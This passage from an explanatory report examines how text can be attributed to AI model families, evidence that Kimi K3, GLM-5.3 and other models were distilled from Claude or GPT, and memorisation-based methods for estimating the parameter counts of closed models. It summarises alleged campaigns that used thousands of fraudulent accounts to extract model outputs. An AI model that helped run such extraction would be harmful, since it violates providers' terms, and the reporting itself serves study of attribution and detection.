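| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 90.6% | 9.3% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | Zhipu | 31.5% | 63.6% | 4.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | 15.2% | 84.7% | 0.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Moonshot | 14.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo | MiniMax | 6.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 56.4% | 43.6% | 0.1% |
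| Grok-4.7 | xAI | 92.2% | 7.8% | 0.1% |

Five of these models have a share for one family as high as the known students' shares. But ATLAS had to choose one of the three families even for a model that had learned from none of them.

Two older models, Falcon3-7B and Granite-3.0-8B, give some idea of what that looks like. Nobody has reported that either learned from GPT, Claude or Gemini, and ATLAS divided their texts fairly evenly, with no family above 44%. For 68% of Falcon's texts and 75% of Granite's, no adapter beat unmodified Qwen. The figure was at most 0.4% for the models in the table.

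A good fit to the adapters is not enough to identify a distilled model. Falcon3 and Granite 3.0 both date from late 2024, and newer models may fit better simply because they are newer. Four other recent open models (A.X-K2, K-EXAONE-2.0, Motif-3 and Solar-Open2) support that suspicion. They have no established teacher either, yet at most 1.5% of their texts failed to fit any adapter. ATLAS named GPT for 59% to 73% of their texts, compared with 30.2% for the Llama student that did learn from GPT-5.

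A similar problem affects the Claude results. ATLAS attributed about a third of the texts from newer Gemini versions to Claude, so some of the resemblance to Claude may come from a style that recent models share. A shared style is unlikely to explain all of the resemblance, because the shares for Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.2 are much higher, and Grok-4.7, which is newer than both, resembles GPT.

### Two answers for Kimi K2.6

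Desai and colleagues' results for Kimi K2.6 seem to contradict these findings. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed 77% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Moonshot, whereas ATLAS attributed 85% of them to Claude.

The main reason is that "Moonshot" was not one of ATLAS's possible answers. Suppose that a system with Moonshot as an option gives a typical K2.6 text a 60% probability of coming from Moonshot, 30% from Anthropic, 7% from OpenAI and 3% from Google. If we remove Moonshot and rescale the remaining 40%, Anthropic's probability rises to 30/40, or 75%, with no new evidence from the text. K2.6 can have a recognisable style of its own and still be closer to Claude than to GPT or Gemini.

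A judge can recognise that style only if it has learned it. Claude Opus 5.5 named Moonshot for only 29% of the K2.6 texts, and Gemini 4 Argon did so for 8%. The kind of text may also matter, since Desai and colleagues' texts were much longer than MAABench's.

ATLAS's output for these models is best read as a ranking of three families. A reader who takes "Claude" to name the author will be wrong about every K2.6 text given that label.

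### Newer releases that lose their developer's style

A free choice no longer helped with Kimi K3. Fable 5.2 recognised most texts from the three earlier Kimi models but none from K3. It showed the same pattern with Alibaba's Qwen models.

| Developer | Earlier releases: right developer named | Newest releases: right developer named | Usual answer for the newest releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 57%, K2.5 93%, K2.6 77% | Kimi K3 0% | Claude |
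| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 72B 87%, Qwen3 235B 80%, Qwen3.6 27B 89% | Qwen3.8 27B 1%, Qwen3.8 Max 0% | GPT |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.5 5%, GLM-4.7 26%, GLM-5.1 11% | GLM-5.3 0% | Claude |
| MiniMax | M2.5 7% | M3 0%, M3.1 Flash 0% | GPT |
| xAI | Not tested | Grok 4.7 5% | GPT |

The change took less than three months, from Moonshot's release of K2.6 on 20 April 2026 to its release of K3 on 16 July. The figures for Zhipu and MiniMax are less informative, because Fable 5.2 rarely identified their earlier models either.

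ATLAS and the judges agree where they overlap. The judges mostly named Claude for MiniMax M2.5 and nearly always GPT for M3. ATLAS placed M2.7 Turbo very close to Claude and M3 slightly closer to GPT. Both methods also put Grok 4.7 with GPT. This agreement is meaningful because a chat model might name a developer just because it is famous, while ATLAS compares token probabilities and doesn't use any developer's reputation.

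### A "Claude" verdict when Kimi K3 is a possible source

The damage to precision can be severe. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of texts by Claude and Kimi K3, and a system answers "Claude" for 98% of the Claude texts and 89% of the K3 texts. The share of its "Claude" verdicts that are right is then

98 / (98 + 89) = 52%

The system identifies almost every Claude text, but a verdict of "Claude" is very weak evidence, since it multiplies the odds that Claude wrote the text by only 98/89, or about 1.1.

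Collecting more texts from the same source helps little. Suppose an investigator has twenty posts from one account and the system attributes them all to Claude. Even if its errors on different posts were independent, this would favour Claude over K3 by only about 7 to 1. K3's resemblance to Claude affects all its posts, so the errors probably aren't independent and the ratio could be lower.

The investigator could instead collect labelled examples of K3's text and train a classifier to separate it from Claude's. Modarres and colleagues found that a classifier trained on examples from both a student model and its teacher can clearly tell them apart. Until someone trains one for K3 and Claude, "Claude or a model that writes like it" is a more accurate label.

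### Whether the judges just guessed a famous name

Judges sometimes default to a familiar name. That is a serious possibility here because every model in the "newest" column except MiniMax M3 came out after Fable 5.2's training data ends.

But Fable 5.2 named the right developer for at least 97% of the texts by each new model that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released after June. It had also learned to recognise Kimi and Qwen. If K3 still wrote like K2.6, we would expect the judge to name Moonshot for at least some of K3's texts. The comparison isn't perfect, since the judge has probably seen much more text by the three large developers' models.

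The judges' explanations help separate guessing from real resemblance. Opus 5.5 and Argon also attributed most of the original Kimi K2's texts to Claude (88% and 93%), but they cited few of the habits that set Claude apart. For K3 they gave nearly the same answers but cited many more of those habits, so they seem to have been guessing about K2 and responding to the text for K3. All three of the best judges noted Claude's dry wit in texts by K3 and GLM-5.3. Opus 5.5 also noted endings that return to the opening and quotations in the last line, while Argon noted spaces around dashes and asides in parentheses.

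Desai and colleagues then repeated their comparison of word frequencies and punctuation for the models outside the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Knowledge of model names cannot affect this calculation. The closer a model's style was to Claude's relative to GPT's, the more often the judges attributed its texts to Claude, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean identical orderings). The calculation also reproduced MiniMax's switch, with M2.5 closest to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and M3, on news and op-eds, closest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

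The newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models, apart from Qwen3.8 27B, were at a distance of 0.21 to 0.24 from their nearest Claude or GPT model, while their predecessors were at least 0.27 away. Two random halves of a single model's texts were about 0.2 apart. Half-samples vary more than full ones, so two full samples from one model would probably be less than 0.2 apart, and the newest models are probably less similar to their nearest match than this comparison suggests.

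### Other ways to pick up a rival's style

Models can also develop similar styles because their developers trained them in similar ways. Desai and colleagues cite Clark and colleagues (2026), who found that recent models from several companies share a dense style that packs a lot of information into few words. To test whether this explained the resemblance, Desai and colleagues measured six signs of density, such as long strings of nouns and unusual word pairs, and statistically removed their effect from the other features.

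K3's movement towards Claude shrank to 48% of its original size and GLM-5.3's to 71%. The movement of the newest Qwen and MiniMax models towards GPT didn't shrink. K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model in stories, news and op-eds. So about half of K3's change may be part of a wider trend, and the rest is more specific to Claude.

The test covers only one known trend, and the six measures explained 6% to 8% of the variation in the other features on average. If two developers gave their human raters similar instructions, for example, their models could share habits unrelated to density.

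Web data are another possible source. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 31% of the tokens in a quality-filtered sample of the web from August 2026. A developer that trains on such pages learns from other companies' models without prompting them. We would expect this to move many developers' models gradually towards the most common sources, which fits the moderate lean towards GPT in A.X-K2, K-EXAONE-2.0, Motif-3 and Solar-Open2. It explains K3 poorly, because K3 lost Moonshot's recognisable style within three months. It also doesn't explain why K3 moved towards Claude while Qwen3.8 moved towards GPT.

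A developer could also train on public collections of chatbot answers, as Vicuna's developers did in 2023. This is technically distillation, but the developer doesn't need an account with the chatbot's provider. A model's style alone doesn't show whether its developer used a public collection or collected the answers itself.

On this evidence, the most likely explanation for K3 and GLM-5.3 is that they were trained on Claude's outputs in some form. The case is weaker for models that lean moderately towards GPT, because web data alone could explain the lean.

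### What the accusers allege and what xAI's owner admitted

The public accusations rest mainly on records of who used the models, so they are largely independent of the evidence from style. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

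Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests. In Moonshot's case, it says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The main targets were coding, software tool use and step-by-step reasoning. A student model trained on whole answers may learn Claude's prose style along with these skills, though nothing in the post suggests that anyone wanted the style.

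Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI made similar accusations early in 2026. An OpenAI memo to a US House committee concerned DeepSeek in particular. This is consistent with ATLAS's finding that DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes more like GPT than like Claude.

In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on model distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

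The details that Desai and colleagues collected from the advisory and from Anthropic's later reports fit the stylistic evidence well for two models:

| Model | Release | Alleged source | Alleged timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Campaign against Claude from May to July |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 August 2026 | Several frontier models, for cybersecurity skills | 17-day campaign against Claude Opus 4.8 in June and July |

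Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, five weeks before Moonshot released K3. Moonshot could hardly have pretrained a large model on Fable's answers in that time, but it could have used them in post-training, which strongly influences style.

The only admission in this record comes from Elon Musk, who owns the American company xAI. He testified in court in April 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Grok 4.7 appeared five months later, so the testimony doesn't establish how xAI trained that model. But it makes distillation a more plausible reason for Grok's resemblance to GPT.

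Except for Musk's testimony, all these accounts come from the accusers. Anthropic competes with the companies it named, and in its February post it also argues for restrictions on chip exports to China. The post describes the evidence but doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it.

The dispute is also more about permission than technique. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" but objects to the fraudulent accounts and the breach of its terms. In July, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the White House had similarly accused Moonshot of copying Fable but defended legitimate distillation as vital to open models.

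### How far a resemblance in style goes

With thousands of texts and a suitable list of candidate models, comparing styles can show that one model writes more like Claude than like GPT or Gemini, but not how it came to write that way, whether anyone broke a contract, or which Claude version was involved.

The comparison also doesn't show which model learned from the other, because the distance between K3 and Claude is the same in both directions. Release dates can rule out some directions of copying, but not copying through a third model. If another company trained a model on K3's answers, that model might also write like Claude even though the company had never used Claude.

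A model that doesn't write like another may still have been trained on its output. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba ran the largest campaign and used it to distil Claude into Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.7. Yet Fable 5.2 attributed 89% of Qwen3.6 27B's texts to Alibaba. If the allegation is true and covers that model, Alibaba trained it on Claude's answers without making its stories and articles read like Claude's, perhaps because most of those answers were code.

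## Estimating a model's size from what it writes

A student model can copy its teacher's style with far fewer parameters. An investigator could tell the two apart using signs of size that don't depend on style, but the wording of finished texts contains only weak ones. How much a model can recall is a much stronger sign of its size, though measuring that requires questioning the model.

### Which settings showed in Grover's text

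In *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to identify a model's settings from its text alone. They used Grover, a news-writing model that comes in three sizes (Base, Large and Mega). For each of about 90,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles, they had Grover write one new article under each setting.

Besides size, they varied how much of the original article Grover received and how it sampled words. With top-k sampling, a model chooses only among the k most probable tokens. With top-p sampling, it chooses from the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The table gives the best classifier's accuracy for each comparison. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

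| What differed | Values | Accuracy | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 | 70.2% | 55% |
| Top-k | 10, 30, 50 | 63.9% | 46% |
| Top-p, closer values | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 55.4% | 33% |
| Tokens of the original supplied | 10, 50, 100 | 45.7% | 19% |
| Model size | Base, Large, Mega | 43.7% | 16% |
| Tokens supplied, closer values | 10, 20, 30 | 35.1% | 3% |

Model size had a weak but detectable effect on the text. A classifier that ignored word order did as well as the more complex ones, so the effect was mostly on word choice. Suzuki and colleagues later reached 33% after correction on three sizes, using at least ten times as much training text per model. Both experiments made size easier to detect by comparing models from one family.

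Size is also harder to estimate when the sampling settings are unknown, because even small changes in top-p altered Grover's text more than a change of size did. An investigator may be able to estimate some settings first. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) describes how to find the temperature at which a given model would have been most likely to produce a text. But the result depends on the reference model, and an investigator who doesn't know the text's source can't be sure of choosing a suitable one.

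### Famous books as a memory test

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) measures recall instead of style. The web contains many copies of *Alice in Wonderland*, so nearly every general-purpose model has been trained on the book repeatedly. A larger model has more room to store the book's exact words, so it should do better than a smaller model at supplying the next word after a fragment from the middle of a chapter.

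The basic measurement is the accuracy α(M, T, l), the share of tested places in text T where model M gives the right next word after seeing the previous l words. Nikolić measured it on 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, with l set to 4, 8, 10, 12, 16 and 24. The test covered 100 random places for each text and length. At each place, the model received five differently worded prompts and succeeded if any of its answers was right.

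Some of those successes reflect a general ability to predict English. To remove that part, Nikolić ran the same test on four recent, obscure works and subtracted the average accuracy on them:

lifted accuracy = α(M, T, l) − β(M, l)

where β(M, l) is the model's average accuracy on the obscure texts. With only four such texts, β is imprecise, so the method keeps both the raw and the lifted accuracies. That makes 2 × 6 × 37 = 444 numbers per model, which take 123,000 queries to collect.

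Principal component analysis then reduces the 444 numbers to one index, z, which is the weighted sum that varies most from model to model. The analysis does not use the models' sizes, so z reflects size only if size is the main reason the numbers differ between models.

### Turning the index into a parameter count

Nikolić calculated z for 19 open models of known size, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the parameter count:

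ln θ = ln A + Bz, which gives θ = 41.18 × e^(0.62z) billion parameters

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model supplies the right word after 60% of the twelve-word fragments from *Alice* and 25% of those from the obscure texts. Its raw accuracy is 60%, and its lifted accuracy is the difference, 35 points. If all 444 numbers together give a z of 1.5, the estimated size is 41.18 × e^0.93, or about 104 billion parameters. If z were 2, the estimate would be 142 billion, so an error of 0.5 in z can change the estimate by more than a third.

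The curve fits the 19 models closely, with the index accounting for 95% of the variation in log size (R² = 0.95). When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the other 18, every prediction was between half and twice the true value. Nikolić therefore halves each estimate to get a lower bound, which would be 52 billion in the example.

The approach assumes that all models have seen the famous texts about equally often. In support, Nikolić ranked the famous texts by each model's accuracy and found an average correlation of 0.91 between the models' rankings, compared with 0.43 for the obscure texts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a repetitive text is easier for every model to predict, which would produce similar rankings even without equal exposure, and a ranking of only four obscure texts is very noisy.

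### Deciding which of two models is larger

Nikolić also compares models in pairs. For each famous text, the test averages the difference in accuracy between models f and g over the six lengths, which gives 37 scores. If neither model had an advantage, each score would be equally likely to favour f or g. The test therefore reverses the signs of the scores in many combinations and counts how often the total is at least as large as the original total. If this happens less than 5% of the time, Nikolić concludes that f is larger.

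For example, if there are five texts and all favour f, only one of the 32 possible combinations of signs gives a total that large, so the probability is 1/32, or about 3%, and f passes. Each text counts once because its six scores tend to rise and fall together, and counting them separately would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Across all 342 ordered pairs of the 19 models, about 91% of the test's "larger" verdicts were right. The test found about 87% of the pairs in which the first model was larger, and 97% of those in which it was at least 70% larger. The 5% threshold controls only for chance differences in recall, so it can't prevent errors that occur because the smaller model recalls books better.

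### Total and active parameters

All 19 models are dense, meaning they use every parameter to produce each token. Many recent models are instead mixtures of experts, in which a router picks a few of many sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, has 397 billion parameters in total but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

The "size" of a mixture-of-experts model can mean its total or its active parameters. Active parameters largely determine the computation per token, while total parameters limit how much the model can store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that, across 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in factual recall and active parameters for 41%. This gap may be exaggerated because the active counts cover a narrow range, which makes any relationship with recall harder to detect.

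Nikolić's curve describes dense models. A mixture of experts usually memorises less than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, so a very large model can still score low. Heavy fine-tuning can also erase memorised text, and safety filters can block it. The method therefore gives only a minimum parameter count, which is either half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the target beats in the pairwise test, whichever is higher.

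The bound was below the true total for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models that Nikolić tested, but often far below. MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters and had a bound of 111 billion. At the other extreme, WizardLM-2 8x22B has 176 billion parameters and had a bound of 151 billion. The curve's estimate for WizardLM was 302 billion, so the bound was valid only because it was half the estimate.

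Sixteen successes are also too few to show that the bounds are safe. If one bound in six were wrong, sixteen correct bounds in a row would still occur about 5% of the time.

### Bounds for models of undisclosed size

Nikolić then tested 21 closed models, treating each as a possible mixture of experts. These are some of the results, in billions of parameters:

| Model | Lower bound | Curve's estimate before halving |
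|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 | 866 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 | 563 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 | 99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 405 | 638 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 104 | 144 |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 | 163 |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 | 122 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12 | 21 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 104 | 96 |

The bounds put Opus above Sonnet and Sonnet above Haiku, although the method had no information about Anthropic's product lines. This supports the idea that the index tracks something close to size.

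Nikolić goes further and suggests that OpenAI has stopped enlarging its main models, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have the same bound. The bounds can't support that, because models with equal bounds can differ greatly in size. Four of the open models also got a bound of exactly 111 billion, and their true totals ranged from 397 billion to a trillion parameters.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

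Li used facts instead of famous texts. A model can't work out the year in which a minor museum opened, so it has to have stored the date, and storage takes parameters. The benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Another model grades the answers, and the score A is the average share of correct answers across the tiers. Li fitted the line

A = a × log₁₀ N + b

to 93 open models, where N is the total number of parameters. The fit has an R² of 0.91. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score.

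Reversing the formula gives an estimate of N but magnifies errors. A model that scores five points lower, for whatever reason, appears to be half the size. When Li left out each open model in turn, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, and the 90% prediction range runs from about a third to three times the estimate.

A model can score low because it refuses to answer. With reasoning switched off, Li's estimates for Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the fall to the later versions refusing more often, since a refusal scores the same as not knowing the answer. Estimates for models that refuse often are therefore also best read as lower bounds.

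Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports Elon Musk's statement that Grok 4 has 3 trillion total parameters, which allows a rare check on a size estimate for a closed model. Li's estimate is 2 trillion, with a range of 0.6 to 6.3 trillion. Musk's figure falls within that range, but the range spans a factor of ten, so the match is only weak evidence that the method is accurate.

### A good fit that left the answer open

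Li's first version, from April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturgeon and Chan (2026) reran the analysis and found two serious problems. The scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code set negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the description in Li's paper. This helped small models, which guess a lot, and changed the slope of the line. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had incorrect reference answers, often because several researchers shared a name. Fixing both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, with a range of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion.

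Sturgeon and Chan take the change as evidence that the estimates depend too much on the choice of method, and they don't regard 1.5 trillion as the right answer either. Li agreed and replied with a list of alternative scoring rules, which put GPT-5.5 anywhere from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li also wrote that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

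Fit to the open models helps little in choosing among these rules. One rule had an R² of 0.917 and gave 8.8 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, while another had an R² of 0.878 and gave 3.1 trillion. The largest closed models probably lie near or beyond the end of the calibration data, where few open models constrain the line. A small change in slope can therefore change their estimated sizes a lot while hardly affecting the fit.

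Li's revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 questions and estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The general relationship between recall and size still held after the criticism, as did the finding that newer open models recall about as many obscure facts as older ones of the same size.

Li's and Nikolić's methods can also disagree about which model is larger. Nikolić's curve puts Claude Opus 4.6 at seven times the size of GPT-4.1, while Li's puts GPT-4.1 at 2.2 trillion parameters and Opus 4.6 at no more than 1.6 trillion. Neither company has published a parameter count, so outsiders can't tell which order is right. The methods may disagree partly because GPT-4.1 almost always guesses when it lacks a fact, while Claude models often decline to answer.

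### Models of the same size that remember different amounts

Recall also depends on what a model has read and how it learned. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the works existed and were relevant. They modelled the quality of the references, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

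where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Across 16 dense models, size alone accounted for 42% of the variation in quality, and the topic's popularity for another 18%.

Much of the rest came from differences between the models. Llama models did better than expected for their size, while Gemma and Qwen models did worse. Models of equal size differed in quality by up to 0.23, about as much as a tenfold increase in size adds within the Llama family. Size estimates are therefore more reliable when the investigator knows the model's family and can compare the model with others in it.

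Training data can greatly weaken the link between a model's factual recall and its size. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which models were trained on anonymised text so that they would learn language without learning facts. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, an ordinary Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 40.3%, while its counterpart trained on anonymised text scored 3.8%. An ordinary model with only 135 million parameters scored 12.5%, so the model trained on anonymised text would look smaller, judged by recall, than one less than a twentieth of its size.

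Distillation can have a similar effect. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the same million texts. One copy learned from the texts directly, and the other learned to match the token probabilities of a 12-billion-parameter teacher. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of a training text and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly.

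| Model | Parameters | Texts reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 12 billion | 0.33% |
| Copy trained directly | 1.4 billion | 0.17% |
| Distilled student | 1.4 billion | 0.07% |

The student was slightly better than the other copy at predicting new text, even though it had memorised less than half as much. A recall test could therefore underestimate a distilled model's size, although its prose makes it look larger than it is. The effect may be weaker for famous books, which appear in training data many more times than the texts in this experiment did.

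### Why an ordinary passage hides the size of its author

These methods require an investigator to query the model. Nikolić chooses the fragments and Li chooses the questions, so their tests can cover material that the model hasn't memorized. Someone who finds an anonymous paragraph online has only what the prompt asked for or the model happened to include. A paragraph about saving money might not contain a single fact that a small model would get wrong, and it wouldn't show which facts were left out because the model hadn't learned them.

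Llama 3.1 8B and 70B differ greatly in knowledge, but ordinary prompts rarely expose the gap. Modarres and colleagues could barely tell the two models' answers apart. When Smith and colleagues asked for references, however, 30% of those from the 8B model were fully correct, compared with 63% of those from the 70B model.

Li's tiers give a rough idea of how strongly a correct fact in a text favours a larger model. In the fourth tier, a tenfold increase in size adds about 30 points to the score. If a small model gets 30% of such facts right and a model ten times larger gets 60% right, a correct one doubles the odds in favour of the larger model. In the easiest tier, the increase is only 7 points. If the two models get 90% and 97% of those facts right, a correct one multiplies the odds by less than 1.1. Most facts in everyday writing are probably of the easy kind.

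Five independent fourth-tier facts would favour the larger model by 32 to 1 if the model recalled them from memory. But a text full of obscure, correct details doesn't rule out a small model, because the user may have supplied the details or the model may have found them with a search engine.

Errors can be more revealing. In Smith and colleagues' test, eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B cited the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. An invented bibliography like this suggests a weak model but not a particular parameter count. Such errors are rare in ordinary prose, and an editor may remove them.

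### Small models that write like large ones

If a text contains no obscure facts, an investigator has to rely on the quality and style of the writing, and both have become poor guides to size. The 38% score on six size classes in 2023 was partly due to very small models whose text was visibly clumsy. Better data and training have since made small models much more capable. Li estimates that, at a fixed size, open models gained about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while their recall of obscure facts hardly changed.

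By August 2026, a small model could nearly match some of the largest open ones on a general measure of ability. Willison (2026) noted that Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point below GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion). The index doesn't measure prose style, but these close scores make a text's competence weak evidence that a large model wrote it.

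Distillation removes the remaining clues in style, because a student model can learn its teacher's phrasing and structure from examples without storing everything the teacher knows. Claude Fable 5.2 usually attributed Qwen3.8 27B's stories and articles to GPT. Whatever the cause of that style, a size class based on how older GPT models wrote would probably be wrong for Qwen3.8 27B. If an investigator can identify the exact model and its developer has published the parameter count, looking up that number is far more reliable than estimating it from the prose.
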